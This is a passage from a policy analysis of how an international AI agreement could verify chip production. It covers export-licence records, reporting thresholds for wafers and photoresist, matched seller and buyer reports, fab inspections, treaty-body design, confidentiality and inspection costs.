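The closest thing to a fab-by-fab record covers the memory-chip plants that two South Korean companies, Samsung and SK Hynix, run in China. Until the end of 2025, both companies had validated end-user status, a standing American authorisation to receive approved equipment at named sites. In return, they had to keep records and accept visits from American officials.

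Samsung and SK Hynix now need new licences every year to install American equipment at their Chinese plants, according to Kommersant's *Samsung и SK Hynix модернизируют свои китайские заводы по выпуску продвинутых чипов* (2026), a Russian newspaper article from October that cites Reuters. Both companies are upgrading the plants to make more advanced memory, and Samsung told Reuters that it was working closely with the US government.

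A yearly application for a known site is much like the chemical convention's declarations of anticipated activities, because the US government learns in advance which American machines a company wants to add to which fab. If an AI agreement used a similar form, a verifier could compare a fab's planned equipment with its declared capacity before the machines arrived.

But the file covers only equipment subject to American rules. China Economic Review's *Samsung, SK Hynix test Chinese chips as hedge against US controls* (2026) reports, from unnamed sources, that both companies have been evaluating etching machines from the Chinese manufacturer AMEC for about two years, as an alternative in case Washington tightens its rules. If they install the machines, the fabs will gain capacity that appears in no American licence.

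American companies had warned of a similar effect in their comments on the 2022 rules, predicting that foreign customers would redesign their supply chains to avoid American products. A verifier who relied on licence files would gradually lose track of the fabs whose owners most disliked the licences. An agreement should therefore require each fab to report every machine, including those made in its own country.

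### Licences for materials

Japan has shown that a government can license consumables shipment by shipment. In July 2019 it began requiring individual licences for exports to South Korea of hydrogen fluoride, certain photoresists and fluorinated polyimide, a plastic used in displays. Exporters could previously cover many shipments with one licence. Japan cited problems with export control, while South Korea saw the change as retaliation for South Korean court rulings on wartime forced labour.

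For nearly four years, Japanese officials could see who was ordering these materials, how much, and for which factory, which is roughly what site reports would contain. The experience also suggests that buyers would switch suppliers if they saw the reports as a threat. South Korean chipmakers turned to domestic producers and other countries for hydrogen fluoride, and imports from Japan fell sharply. Japan ended the special requirement in March 2023, so as of late 2026 it is a precedent but not a current source of data.

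China's rules of October 2025 would have gone further. One notice would have required companies outside China to get a Chinese licence to export certain goods if Chinese rare earths made up at least 0.1 per cent of the goods' value. Chipmakers and their suppliers use these metals in magnets, polishing materials and protective coatings. Officials would have reviewed applications case by case when the goods were for making logic chips of 14 nm or below, memory chips with 256 or more layers, or the machines and materials for producing them.

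Beijing suspended the October rules for a year, before their main requirements for foreign-made goods took effect. On 9 November 2026 it extended the suspension by two months, according to AsiaOne's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026). Makhana Mornings' *China extends a limited export-control pause to January 10* (2026) reports that the extension runs to 10 January 2027 and covers six notices, including the one on foreign-made goods.

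Since April 2025, China has required exporters to obtain case-by-case licences for seven other rare earths, and Global Rift's *China's Rare-Earth Truce Now Expires January 10* (2026) confirms that this older control is still in force. One of the seven is yttrium, whose oxide protects the inside of etching chambers. China has also paused some restrictions on sending gallium, germanium and other critical minerals to the United States until 27 January 2027 (Open Magazine's *China extends critical mineral export restrictions suspension to US until January 2027* (2026)).

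The United States already requires exporters to find out what kind of chips a Chinese fab makes, and China has written a rule, now suspended, that would require similar information about fabs elsewhere. Both governments evidently consider it reasonable to request this information about foreign fabs. That might make a reciprocal requirement easier to negotiate in an AI agreement, although both sides designed their rules to gain leverage over the other.

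### Why the licence files do not add up to a declaration system

Suppose a state moves an immersion machine from one of its declared fabs to a secret one, then uses a trading company to buy Japanese immersion resist, German wafers, South Korean nitrogen trifluoride and American pressure gauges.

The Dutch government might have a licence for the machine, but the licence would give the declared fab's address. The American government would probably have a licence for the gauges, with whatever customer the trading company named. The resist, wafers and gas are on none of the usual lists, so nobody would need a licence to export them unless the exporting governments had rules about the end user or end use. Those two licences would be the only ones on file, and neither government would have a duty to show its file to the other. Even if they shared them, nothing in the files would suggest a secret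 fab.

A shared system would first need common definitions, which are getting harder to agree on. The main forum for dual-use goods outside the chemical, nuclear and missile fields is the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of more than forty states. It decides by consensus, so Russia's membership limits the new controls it can adopt. The United States introduced its 2023 equipment rules without waiting for the group's agreement.

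Other governments have done the same. The UK marks entries from Wassenaar with a W, but some of its newer chip entries lack the mark, including the one on know-how for the "gate-all-around" transistors in the latest chips. The European Union's 2025 list also includes goods that its members accepted but the international groups could not agree on. If two governments define a machine differently, one may record a sale that the other does not, as already happens with chemical mixtures.

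Licences also show only that a shipment was permitted, not whether it was delivered. Most chipmaking goods have no equivalent of the chemical convention's import reports, so even an analyst with every licence file in the world would have records only from the sellers' side.

The American, Dutch and Japanese export controls focus on China and a few other countries, and many sales between allies need no individual licence, so the licence files contain far more information about fabs in Wuxi or Xi'an than about fabs in Arizona or Taiwan. China would have little reason to join a system built on records that could expose an undeclared fab in China but not one in the United States.

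## How would thresholds, matched reports and inspections work for chip inputs?

A licence file shows what one government allowed its own companies to sell. A declaration system for chip inputs would also need rules for how small a purchase must be to go unreported, how to compare the seller's report with the buyer's, and where inspectors can go to check both.

### How low the threshold has to be

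The highest safe reporting threshold for an input depends on three numbers: *c*, the amount a fab uses per wafer start (one silicon wafer entering production); *W*, the number of wafer starts a year that would matter to the agreement; and *k*, the number of buyers among whom a cheating state might split its purchases.

A hidden fab of that size uses *cW* of the input each year. However the state divides the purchases, the largest of the *k* buyers must take at least the average share, *cW/k*. So if *T* is the yearly purchase at which a buyer has to report, the rule is:

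*T* ≤ *cW/k*

If the threshold were any higher, the state could give each buyer an equal share and none of them would have to report.

*W* is a political choice. Governments might decide, for example, that 100,000 undeclared AI accelerators a year would matter. That is about 0.5 per cent of the world's frontier AI chips, based on the count of 20.2 million that Koopmanschap and Barten cite. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimates a range for secret diversion that includes this share. It estimates that China, starting a year before an agreement, could divert between 0.1 and 1.4 per cent of the world's AI computing power without giving the United States unambiguous evidence. The estimate is quoted in a reader's comment on the group's *Additional research for Plan A*. The group says that its members' intuitions differed and that it remains very uncertain.

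If each wafer yields 30 working accelerator chips, the hidden fab has to start 3,334 wafers a year. A secret fab might get far fewer chips per wafer, but it is safer to assume a competent one, which would need to buy fewer wafers. Each wafer start uses one wafer, so *c* is 1. If the state splits its purchases among ten buyers, the threshold can be no higher than 333 wafers a year per buyer.

For photoresist, *c* is harder to work out because a fab coats each wafer many times. In published trials, engineers got an acceptable film from 0.4 to 0.5 millilitres of thin resist per coating, and needed about twice as much for thicker resist. If a chip has 40 layers that need immersion resist, at 0.5 ml each, *c* is 20 ml. The hidden fab would then use 67 litres a year, and the threshold for ten buyers would be 6.7 litres. Coating a modern 300 mm wafer may take more, but the low figure is more cautious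 because it gives a lower threshold.

| Undeclared accelerators per year | Wafer starts, at 30 each | Highest wafer threshold, 10 buyers | Highest photoresist threshold, 10 buyers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 34 | 3 wafers | 0.07 litres |
| 10,000 | 334 | 33 wafers | 0.7 litres |
| 100,000 | 3,334 | 333 wafers | 6.7 litres |
| 1,000,000 | 33,334 | 3,333 wafers | 67 litres |

At 30 chips per wafer, the 16-chip limit in the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues is about half a wafer. No reporting rule for materials could work at that scale. Purchase reports might help find a fab that supplies a large secret programme, but not one that makes a few racks of chips.

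The 333-wafer threshold would catch nearly every lawful user too. A fab that starts 30,000 wafers a month would exceed it in about eight hours. As a rough guess, 200 fabs around the world use 300 mm wafers, and research centres, machine makers, distributors and firms that recycle test wafers might add 300 buyers. That makes 500 reporting buyers, compared with 5,502 declarable chemical sites, so the workload would be reasonable. Far fewer buyers would report an input that only the most advanced fabs use, such as EUV resist. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) puts the number of facilities that fabricate cutting-edge AI chips at under 20.

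The threshold would also need regular revision. Scher and Thiergart cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given AI capability falls by about two-thirds each year. If that continued for two years, about 11,000 accelerators could do work that now takes 100,000, so the threshold would have to fall from 333 wafers to 37.

Stockpiling causes a similar problem. A state that starts buying wafers two years before its secret fab opens, and keeps buying for the two years the fab runs, can halve the amount it has to buy in any one year. The chemical convention's Schedule 2 rule covers the previous three years but counts each one separately, so it would miss this. A rule for wafers should add the years together. Photoresist is harder to stockpile because it usually spoils within a year or so.

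The weakest part of the formula is *k*, the number of front companies, because the cheating state chooses it. With 100 front companies instead of ten, the threshold would have to drop to 33 wafers, little more than one standard shipping box of 25. A better rule for wafers would have suppliers report every delivery, however small, with its address. The few large wafer makers already keep these records for invoicing. An analyst could then add up deliveries by town or by owner. Only the buyers' reports would need a threshold.

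### Matching one delivery at a time

Seller and buyer would each report a delivery's product code, serial or batch number, quantity, date and address. This should produce far fewer mismatches between honest reports than the chemical convention's yearly totals do, about 70 per cent of which disagree.

Suppose that 1 per cent of delivery reports give the wrong quantity. If a country receives 120 deliveries of a product in a year, the chance that all 120 reports are correct is 0.99 to the power of 120, or about 30 per cent. The yearly totals would therefore disagree about 70 per cent of the time, if any difference counted as a mismatch and no errors cancelled out. An analyst who compared the reports one delivery at a time would find that about 99 per cent match, and would know which deliveries to request papers for.

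Chemical mismatches also have other causes, and each detail in the report would remove some of them. A serial number prevents confusion between litres and kilograms. A delivery that leaves in December and arrives in January keeps the same batch number, so it does not create a mismatch in both years' figures. If the supplier assigns the product code and the buyer copies it from the delivery note, two governments cannot classify the same goods differently. A handful of wafer makers could also agree on one set of codes much more easily than thousands of chemical companies could.

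If 200 fabs each took five deliveries of wafers a week, there would be 52,000 deliveries a year. An error rate of 1 per cent would produce 520 mismatches a year, or ten a week, which a small office could resolve while the people who handled the deliveries still remembered them.

Matching the reports only catches deliveries that one side fails to report or that the two sides report differently. If a front company reports its wafers correctly and then moves them to a secret fab, its report will still match the supplier's. The only clue is the address the company gave, so inspectors have to visit it.

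Serial numbers can also be faked. In written testimony to the US House of Representatives' science committee, the analyst Gregory Allen described how smugglers of Nvidia chips, having already sent the servers to China, copied the serial numbers onto other equipment for inspectors to find. A register that relied on labels would have shown that no servers were missing. For a lithography machine, inspectors could compare the numbers on several internal parts with the maker's records, and they should not tell the owner in advance which machine they plan to check.

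*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* describes a register that would track each AI chip from fabrication to destruction, much as nuclear inspectors account for uranium. Inspectors could also check such a register against wafer deliveries. A declared fab that received 10,000 wafers, with a yield of 30 working chips per wafer, should register 300,000 chips. If it registered only 200,000, inspectors would need to look for the other 100,000.

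Matching reports would help much less with bulk materials. Many fabs get their nitrogen from an air-separation plant on or next to the site, so there may be no shipment to report. Acids arrive by tanker and leave as waste, and neither the seller's meter nor the buyer's is exact. A serial number on a tanker of hydrogen fluoride would confirm the delivery but could not show whether the acid went into a declared fab's cleaning baths or into drums for another site.

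Companies may not want competitors to learn whom they supply and how much. *Verifiable Semiconductor Manufacturing*, a survey of ways to check the integrity of chips from design through manufacture, suggests using neutral third parties and data-sharing methods that protect trade secrets. The same approach would suit matching reports, because the office comparing them needs to show people only the deliveries that fail to match.

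### Inputs that never cross a border

Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024), in *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, suggest using customs data to look for imports of chips, equipment or raw materials that are inconsistent with a region's declared facilities. They note that making chips locally is an easy way to evade this check, and the same is true of making the inputs locally.

This gap is growing. An article in American Affairs forecasts that by 2028 every new fab in China will probably be able to run with half its tools made domestically. It argues that American export controls sped this up by pushing Chinese fabs toward domestic tools they would otherwise have avoided. Barnett wants governments to use such controls to keep chipmaking concentrated and allow the equipment only into places likely to comply with future verification. Both may be right, since the controls keep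 the number of countries with advanced fabs small while making the most important of those countries harder to monitor from outside.

The 50 per cent figure probably understates the problem, because a cheating state could put imported machines in its declared fabs, where foreign engineers and inspectors expect to see them, and save the domestic ones for a secret fab. Export reports would still be useful for any type of tool that no domestic company can make well enough. One such type might be sufficient, since a fab cannot work without lithography tools, for example.

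China is trying to remove that dependence too. Reuters found that Chinese scientists had built a prototype EUV machine, according to Semafor's *China advances on its AI ‘Manhattan Project’* (2025). The builders, former ASML engineers working under false names, used parts from older ASML machines. A complete record of ASML's EUV exports would not have included this machine, but a register that tracked old machines until they were destroyed and recorded the removal of critical parts might have provided a clue.

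A state with its own suppliers would therefore have to declare production, as the chemical convention requires. For each listed input, these figures should balance:

opening stock + production + imports = deliveries to declared sites + exports + losses + closing stock

A chip-input declaration would have to include stocks, which the Chemical Weapons Convention's national totals leave out. Domestic suppliers should also report their deliveries site by site, as foreign suppliers would.

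Even a complete balance would be a weak check on wafers. If a state's companies made 10 million wafers a year, the 3,334 that a secret fab needed would be 0.03 per cent of production, and ordinary breakage could hide that many. Production declarations should start with lithography machines, for which they would be far more useful. If a company builds 20 machines a year, one missing machine is 5 per cent of its output, too much to pass as a rounding error. To hide it, the company would also have to falsify its records of lenses, light sources and factory time.

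### Declaring what a site could make

If states had to declare fabs based on what they could make, as they do with versatile chemical plants, machinery would be the obvious measure of capability. Wasil and colleagues suggest that inspectors could use a fab's floor area or its number of lithography machines to estimate the maximum number of chips it can make.

The limit would be very loose. If one immersion machine can in theory handle 60,000 wafer starts a year, the hidden fab's 3,334 would use less than 6 per cent of its capacity. A fab with one immersion machine could make all 100,000 accelerators and still have most of the machine's time left for car chips.

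A state should have to declare any site with at least one EUV or immersion lithography machine, whatever the site makes. It should also declare the plants that make lithography machines, their critical parts, wafers and advanced photoresist, and the packaging plants that attach memory to AI processors. Scher and Thiergart propose a similar registry for key parts of the supply chain, and think governments should choose what to list by studying where the current bottlenecks are.

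Declaring a fab while it is still under construction would also help. Scher and colleagues note that the IAEA gives designers guidelines for making nuclear plants easier to inspect. A chipmaker could likewise plan where to put cameras and seals before it builds the clean room. This would cost much less than interrupting production to install them later.

Under the draft treaty, if a monitored fab closes or changes its purpose, the verifying body also oversees the process before it stops monitoring. A closed fab still contains working machines, so a state could declare a fab, shut it down and quietly move the machines elsewhere without making any purchase record inaccurate.

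### Inspecting fabs, suppliers and their customers

At a declared fab, inspectors would count the machines and compare wafer deliveries with wafer starts and stock. Scher and Thiergart include inventory audits in their plan for fab inspections and rate such inspections as highly feasible within a year.

An audit's chance of detecting diversion depends on how precisely inspectors can account for wafers. Suppose a large fab starts 600,000 wafers a year and secretly sends 3,334 to another site. Breakage and test wafers leave the inspectors' count with a typical error (one standard deviation) of 0.5 per cent, or 3,000 wafers. If the inspectors set their alarm so that a fab that diverts nothing triggers it only 5 per cent of the time, they have about a 30 per cent chance of detecting the diversion. They are almost certain to detect it if they can cut the typical error to 0.1 per cent, which they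 might do by reading the identity code on each wafer and checking broken ones before the fab discards them.

The fab could also lie about its yield. If it gets 30 working chips from each wafer but reports 20, it can hide 100,000 accelerators from every 10,000 wafers, even if it declares them all. That is as many as the hypothetical secret fab would make. Inspectors would have to watch the stage where machines test the finished chips, and count the rejects.

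The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, which Scher and colleagues cite, is a good precedent for monitoring the gates of a supplier's factory. It let inspectors continuously watch the exits of certain plants, weigh vehicles large enough to carry a relevant missile, and x-ray some of them. This could work at a lithography plant because the machines are enormous, but it would be nearly useless at a wafer plant because the secret fab's entire yearly supply would fill 134 boxes and fit in a large van.

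For wafers, inspectors would learn more by visiting the customers. Suppose ten of the 500 reporting buyers are fronts, and inspectors visit 100 of the 500 at random. They would have nearly a 90 per cent chance of reaching at least one front, compared with 20 per cent if the state had used only one front. Splitting purchases helps a cheat stay below thresholds but makes random visits more likely to reach a front, so the two measures work much better together. This assumes that inspectors can recognise a front. They probably could if the address were an empty office, but a real fab that passed on some of its wafers would be much harder to spot.

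On the timing of inspections, Wasil and colleagues point to Blue Lantern, an American programme that checks arms exports before licensing, before shipment and after delivery. For a lithography machine, the checks after delivery should continue for as long as the machine works.

Inspectors would also need access to undeclared places, because none of these visits would otherwise reach an undeclared fab. In nuclear safeguards, an Additional Protocol makes inspections of suspect sites politically easier. Baker found no known major safeguards failure in states with such a protocol, but at most a few known attempts at cheating have tested it. For chips, a delivery address that the state cannot explain should be enough to justify a visit.

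### Might whistleblowers be enough?

Scher and Thiergart doubt that much of this is necessary, mainly for materials. They think a covert chip supply chain would be very difficult to build, and that international regulations with whistleblower programmes may be enough to detect one. They rate the feasibility of tracking raw materials and components as only medium, with one to three years of work needed, and are unsure whether raw materials are specific enough to AI to be worth tracking. They are more positive about tracking critical machines, and expect that tracking EUV machines and similar components could prevent covert production for years.

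The objection is strong because a fab needs many engineers and technicians with years of experience, as IAPS's *Introduction to AI chip making in China* explains, and any of them might talk. Suppose that 1,000 people know enough to expose a secret fab, and that each has a one-in-1,000 chance of informing in a given year. If they decide independently, the chance that somebody informs is 63 per cent in the first year and 95 per cent within three years, odds that wafer reports are unlikely to match.

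But the result depends heavily on the one-in-1,000 figure. If the state chooses loyal staff and watches them closely, the chance per person might be one in 10,000. The fab would then have about a 74 per cent chance of getting through three years without an informant. Baker and colleagues consider whistleblower programmes simple and ready to use, but say their effectiveness is unclear because it depends on how many accomplices there are and how loyal they are. Wasil and colleagues add that a determined government might physically prevent employees from contacting the verifying authority. They suggest regular interviews in person, but the authority cannot arrange these at a fab that the state has not declared.

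The Chinese EUV prototype is evidence both that insiders will talk and that a large project can stay hidden from the public for months. Its builders finished it in early 2025, according to OODA Loop's *How China built its ‘Manhattan Project’ to rival the West*. The machine filled nearly an entire factory floor, but Reuters did not report it until that December. People who knew about the project evidently talked to journalists, even though no treaty protected or rewarded them. Intelligence agencies may have known sooner than the public.

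Input records would be most valuable after an informant had given verifiers a tip. Suppose verifiers think there is a 1 per cent chance of a secret fab in a certain town. A tip that is 20 times as likely if the fab exists as if it does not would raise their estimate to about 17 per cent. If suppliers' records also show unexplained wafer deliveries to the town, and these are ten times as likely if there is a secret fab, the estimate rises to about 67 per cent. A government that would not request a challenge inspection on one informant's word might request one if delivery records supported the tip. Records that show no unexplained deliveries can also cast doubt on a false tip, provided a fab in the town could not get its supplies from unreported domestic sources.

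Declarations would add little if the state made every important input itself, controlled every company that reported, and kept inspectors away from the suppliers. They would also add little if it had stockpiled machines and wafers before the agreement began. In those cases, an informant would be more likely than declarations to reveal a violation.

Thresholds, matched reports and inspections for chip inputs would add nothing if the state hid chips it already had, which is currently much easier than building a fab. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China through 2025, with a median of 660,000. The hypothetical secret fab would take more than six years to make the median number. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* reports the AI Futures Project's estimate that investigators could trace 98.5 per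 cent of existing chips. Even that would leave about 300,000 of the 20.2 million chips untraced, equal to three years of the secret fab's output.

Koopmanschap and Barten think that by the time secret fabs become feasible, hidden data centres will be harder to find than the fabs, because they can be smaller than any fab. If they are right, verifiers should fund the search for existing chips first. But an agreement meant to last for decades would also have to deal with new chips, and a register of lithography machines is easiest to start while few companies make them. Scher and Thiergart themselves warn that tracking could fail if new ways of making chips became practical, which would be particularly worrying if highly capable AI systems helped to develop them.

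## Who would run such a system, and would states and firms accept it?

An organization would have to keep a register of lithography machines, employ the inspectors and persuade governments to hand over their companies' delivery records. The chemical and nuclear systems suggest that this could be either a treaty body that any state can join, with its own inspectors and much the same duties for every member, or a group of supplier governments.

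### A treaty body or a club of suppliers

The best argument for a club is speed. India tested its nuclear device in 1974, and the suppliers published their first guidelines less than four years later. After the Gulf War, they agreed on a dual-use list in about a year. By contrast, diplomats spent most of the 1980s negotiating the Chemical Weapons Convention. They finished the text in 1992, and it did not take effect until 1997.

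A club for chip inputs could start even faster because the Netherlands, Japan and the United States already license exports of chipmaking machines. It would not need China's signature or any inspectors.

But states outside a supplier group tend to resent it. In a history the IAEA published for them, the nuclear suppliers acknowledge complaints that their group has tried to deprive other states of nuclear technology and that it sets requirements for countries that had no say in them. They reply that most members are major importers and have to give the same assurances as anyone else. This is a reasonable answer for members without nuclear weapons, but not for those exempt from full-scope safeguards.

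A treaty body can offer outsiders more, because its members can see each other's declarations and its inspectors can enter factories that buy nothing from abroad. In *How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?*, Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari examined 99 verification mechanisms from 33 arms-control treaties. In treaties between two states, the parties inspected each other 95 per cent of the time. In treaties with many members, an institution supplied the inspectors 47 per cent of the time. The paper recommends a new AI organisation modelled on the OPCW.

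These figures show what negotiators chose, but they don't measure whether institutional inspectors catch more cheating. Still, many states cannot easily organise inspections of one another, and a government would find it harder to dismiss a neutral inspector's findings as a rival's propaganda.

Andersson Sundén and colleagues would also let anomalies in monitoring data trigger inspections automatically, because governments are reluctant to accuse a state with a powerful patron. For chip inputs, the trigger would have to be narrow, because a missing box of wafers would usually reflect a clerical error. An unreported lithography machine would justify an automatic inspection.

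Companies may prefer a treaty body too. American chemical manufacturers helped negotiators design the convention's inspections, then lobbied the Senate to ratify it, partly because they would have lost exports if the United States had stayed out. A chip treaty could offer toolmakers a similar bargain by letting them sell more freely to Chinese fabs that accept inspection.

### Room for China, and for Taiwan

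China is one of the largest buyers of chipmaking machines, a growing producer of them, a major supplier of rare earths and gallium, and the main target of current export controls. It joined the chemical convention in 1997 and the nuclear group in 2004. The nuclear group admits new members only by consensus, and China has used this rule to keep India out.

If a chip club admitted China on the same terms, China could veto additions to the list. If the club excluded China, Beijing would see it as the existing export controls under a new name. A treaty body is more likely to include China because it would give Chinese officials information about American fabs in return.

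China also has complaints about treaty bodies. According to China Daily (2025), Wang Daxue, the head of China's delegation to the OPCW's 2025 conference, complained there that members increasingly called votes instead of seeking consensus. Members had passed the 2021 budget decision by 102 votes to 12, with 18 abstentions, according to The Trench's *OPCW*. China would probably want a veto over at least the most intrusive decisions in a chip treaty.

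A harder problem is that other governments could use China's declarations against it. A list of every lithography machine in China, with addresses and serial numbers, would help American officials decide which companies to blacklist and which machines to cut off from servicing. The treaty could forbid this, but officials who had read the declarations would still know what was in them. A more convincing offer would be to guarantee spare parts and servicing for every declared machine that inspectors are allowed to see.

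Taiwan's factories make most of the world's advanced chips, but Taiwan is not a member of the United Nations and cannot join the OPCW. A chip treaty open only to recognised states would therefore leave out the most important fabs. A treaty could include Taiwan by following either of two precedents that Beijing has tolerated. The IAEA has inspected Taiwan's nuclear plants for decades under an arrangement that involves the United States, and Taiwan belongs to the World Trade Organization as a "separate customs territory".

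### What Washington and Beijing have said

In September 2026 the US and China agreed to set up a channel for handling AI incidents, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). They also started a dialogue on the technology's risks and benefits, with another exchange due by November, as Stan (2026) reported in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*. The White House said the leaders had agreed to use the term "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence" (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, 2026).

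Presidents Trump and Xi agreed on "minimum guardrails" for AI when they met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). The next day, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had also agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Neither side has explained how this would work (Udinmwen, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026).

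The United States and China are talking about AI risks, but neither appears to have proposed declaring fabs or admitting inspectors. Counting wafers could not verify a promise about military decisions. The United States also tightened its AI chip export limits just before the Shenzhen meeting, which must have made China more wary of revealing where its fabs get their supplies.

Officials could still use the incident channel to ask privately about an unexplained delivery of wafers in suppliers' records before anyone made a formal accusation. As a modest first step, each country could give the other a list of its fabs that have EUV or immersion machines. Most of these fabs are already public knowledge, so the lists would reveal few secrets, but from then on, having an unlisted fab with these machines would be a breach.

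### How quickly a list can change

The chemical schedules gained no new entries for more than twenty years. In March 2018, attackers in Salisbury, England, poisoned Sergei Skripal, a former Russian double agent, and his daughter with a Novichok, one of a group of Soviet-designed nerve agents that the schedules did not cover. Canada, the Netherlands and the United States proposed an addition that October. The OPCW's members adopted it in November 2019, along with a separate Russian proposal, and the new entries took effect in June 2020, 27 months after the poisoning.

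This was the convention's *fast* procedure, reserved for technical changes. The Executive Council has 90 days to make a recommendation, members have another 90 days to object, and an approved change normally takes effect 180 days after members are notified, so the process takes about a year if nobody objects. In the Novichok case, an objection sent the proposal to the full conference, which added roughly eight months.

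The nuclear suppliers reviewed their lists from 2010 to 2013 and made 54 amendments. They then set up a standing group of technical experts to look for missing entries and outdated limits. But the experts consider only questions referred by another committee, and every change still needs consensus. These constraints may partly explain why the limit for carbon-fibre tubes stayed out of date until 2023.

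Chip processes change at about the same speed as these lists. The Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC began mass-producing 7 nm chips in 2018, 5 nm in 2020, 3 nm at the end of 2022 and 2 nm at the end of 2025. An amendment as slow as the Novichok one would arrive about one generation late.

This is a smaller problem than it seems, because many inputs change much more slowly than chips. Fabs have used 300 mm wafers since the early 2000s. The newest EUV machines have a larger aperture than the first ones but use the same 13.5 nm light, so a definition based on wavelength would still cover them. A list of process generations would have needed three updates since 2018.

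Andersson Sundén and colleagues warn that AI capabilities change every 6 to 24 months, while the chemical convention's inspection rules from 1997 have largely held up. Their warning applies more to inspectors who test AI models than to those who count machines. For chip inputs, the greater danger is an entirely new manufacturing method. Canon, for example, sells a machine that presses circuit patterns into resist instead of projecting an image, so a wavelength test would miss it.

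Provisional entries would be a good remedy. A technical committee could add an item at 60 days' notice, and the entry would lapse after 18 months unless the members confirmed it. A single objecting state could then end an entry after 18 months but could not delay its addition. Governments would probably accept this more readily for reporting than for export bans, since a buyer loses much less by reporting a machine than by not getting it. The committee should also have to remove entries that no longer produce useful information, or the list will only grow.

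A list that is slow to be updated does less harm if the underlying ban is broad, as a ban on all undeclared fabs would be. Using a Novichok as a weapon was already illegal in 2018 under the general purpose criterion, so their absence from the list affected only declarations and inspections.

### What a delivery record gives away

Chipmakers have good reason to keep their purchases secret. Suppose a fab buys 10,000 wafers, each with room for 60 large AI chips, and a chip register shows that it made 300,000 working chips. A competitor who saw both figures could work out that the fab's yield was 50 per cent.

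Suppose the fab also bought 200 litres of immersion photoresist for those wafers, or 20 ml per wafer. At 0.5 ml per coating, the competitor could infer that the recipe has about 40 immersion layers. If usage later fell to 15 ml per wafer, the fab might have moved ten of those layers to EUV. Customers negotiating prices would also want these figures.

The chemical convention protects business information in three main ways, and each makes cheating harder to detect.

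According to OPCW's *Twenty Seventh Annual Meeting of the Confidentiality Commission* (2025), the organisation's confidentiality policy has to balance disclosing enough to demonstrate compliance against protecting confidential information. The policy lets governments classify what they submit at one of three levels, the highest of which is "highly protected". One of the eight states that declared chemical weapons has asked the OPCW to treat its name as highly protected, so the annual report calls it "a State Party", although most observers identify it as South Korea. Staff must sign secrecy agreements that last for five years after they leave.

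The drawback of classifying declarations is that outsiders cannot help check them. Researchers noticed Belgium's isopropanol exports to Syria because they could read public trade statistics.

The convention also allows governments to agree with the OPCW on what inspectors may see at a particular site. At a fab, inspectors might read the serial numbers on the machines but not the settings on their screens. This would protect the recipe but leave inspectors with less evidence for checking the fab's yield. They would still need to see the machines that test finished chips.

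Finally, governments report national totals for trade, without company names. This works for chemicals because many countries have dozens of producers. For lithography machines, it would give ASML almost no privacy, since the Dutch total would be ASML's sales. Verifiers would also lose the delivery addresses, which they need most.

Companies also have to worry about leaks. In April 2018 Dutch authorities expelled four Russian military intelligence officers caught outside the OPCW's headquarters with equipment for breaking into its Wi-Fi. The OPCW still recorded a high volume of cyberattacks in 2024, some sophisticated and aimed at particular staff. Member governments made 10 errors in handling confidential information that year, down from 25 the year before. A register of the world's chip supply chain would be worth more to a thief than most of what the OPCW holds.

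Sealed records would solve part of the problem. When a photoresist maker shipped a batch, its software would combine the delivery record with a random number, turn the result into a short code and send only the code to the verifying body. Nobody could work out the record from the code, but any change to the record would produce a different code. Inspectors could later ask to see one record in every hundred and check that each still matched its code, which would prevent the company from changing its records after it came under suspicion.

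But verifiers cannot add up sealed records by town or owner, which is how they would be most likely to notice an undeclared fab. So for wafers, the verifying body should see the quantity and address of every delivery, while product specifications and prices stay sealed. Chipmakers would still have to trust the verifying body with their wafer volumes, but these are less sensitive than their yields, and industry analysts already estimate them.

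### Staff and money

Verification costs little compared with what it protects. The OPCW's 2026 budget is €82.9 million, including €33.2 million for verification (OPCW, 2025). It has about 100 inspectors, who spent 3,530 inspector days on missions of all kinds in 2024, including 2,223 on the year's 200 industrial inspections. A Schedule 2 inspection took 18 inspector days on average, and an inspection of a plant making unlisted organic chemicals took about eight.

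We can use these figures to make a rough estimate for chip inputs. Suppose again that there are 200 fabs and 300 other wafer buyers. Suppose also that inspectors visit every fab and a fifth of the other buyers once a year, and keep two people at each of three lithography factories on working days.

| Task | Number a year | Inspector days each | Inspector days a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fab visits | 200 | 18 | 3,600 |
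| Visits to other wafer buyers | 60 | 8 | 480 |
| Presence at lithography factories | 3 | 500 | 1,500 |
| Total | | | 5,580 |

About 160 inspectors could do this if they spent as many days in the field as the OPCW's do. Dividing the OPCW's 2026 verification budget by its 2024 inspector days gives about €9,400 a day, so the work would cost around €52 million a year. If the new body had the same overheads as the OPCW, the total would be about €130 million, roughly 1 per cent of the price of one new fab. The true cost could easily be twice as high, because an accurate wafer audit might take much longer than a chemical inspection and the estimate leaves out other suppliers.

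Pay might push it higher too. Andersson Sundén and colleagues put the pay of IAEA and OPCW inspectors at $80,000 to $130,000 a year, against $500,000 to $3 million for senior engineers who develop frontier AI. The gap should be smaller for fab inspectors, who would mostly need experience in chipmaking rather than AI. The OPCW also limits staff to seven years, so it loses experienced people. A chip inspectorate would have a further reason to avoid such a limit, because many of those leaving would go to work for the companies they had inspected.

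Reporting would not take much labour. If the seller and the buyer each spent ten minutes reporting each of 52,000 wafer deliveries a year, the work would fill about ten full-time jobs worldwide. Companies would probably care far more about secrecy and interruptions to production.

Governments do not always pay their dues, even though the sums are small. On 23 November 2026 the OPCW's new Director-General, Sabrina Dallafior, told members that the organisation was missing a quarter of its annual budget, largely because of unpaid American dues (Deutsch, 2026, *US arrears leave chemical weapons watchdog facing budget crisis*). By October the United States had paid only about 20 per cent of what it owed for the year, according to a *Washington Post* report cited by Prime (2026, *США выплатили 20% от положенных взносов в ОЗХО, пишет WP*).

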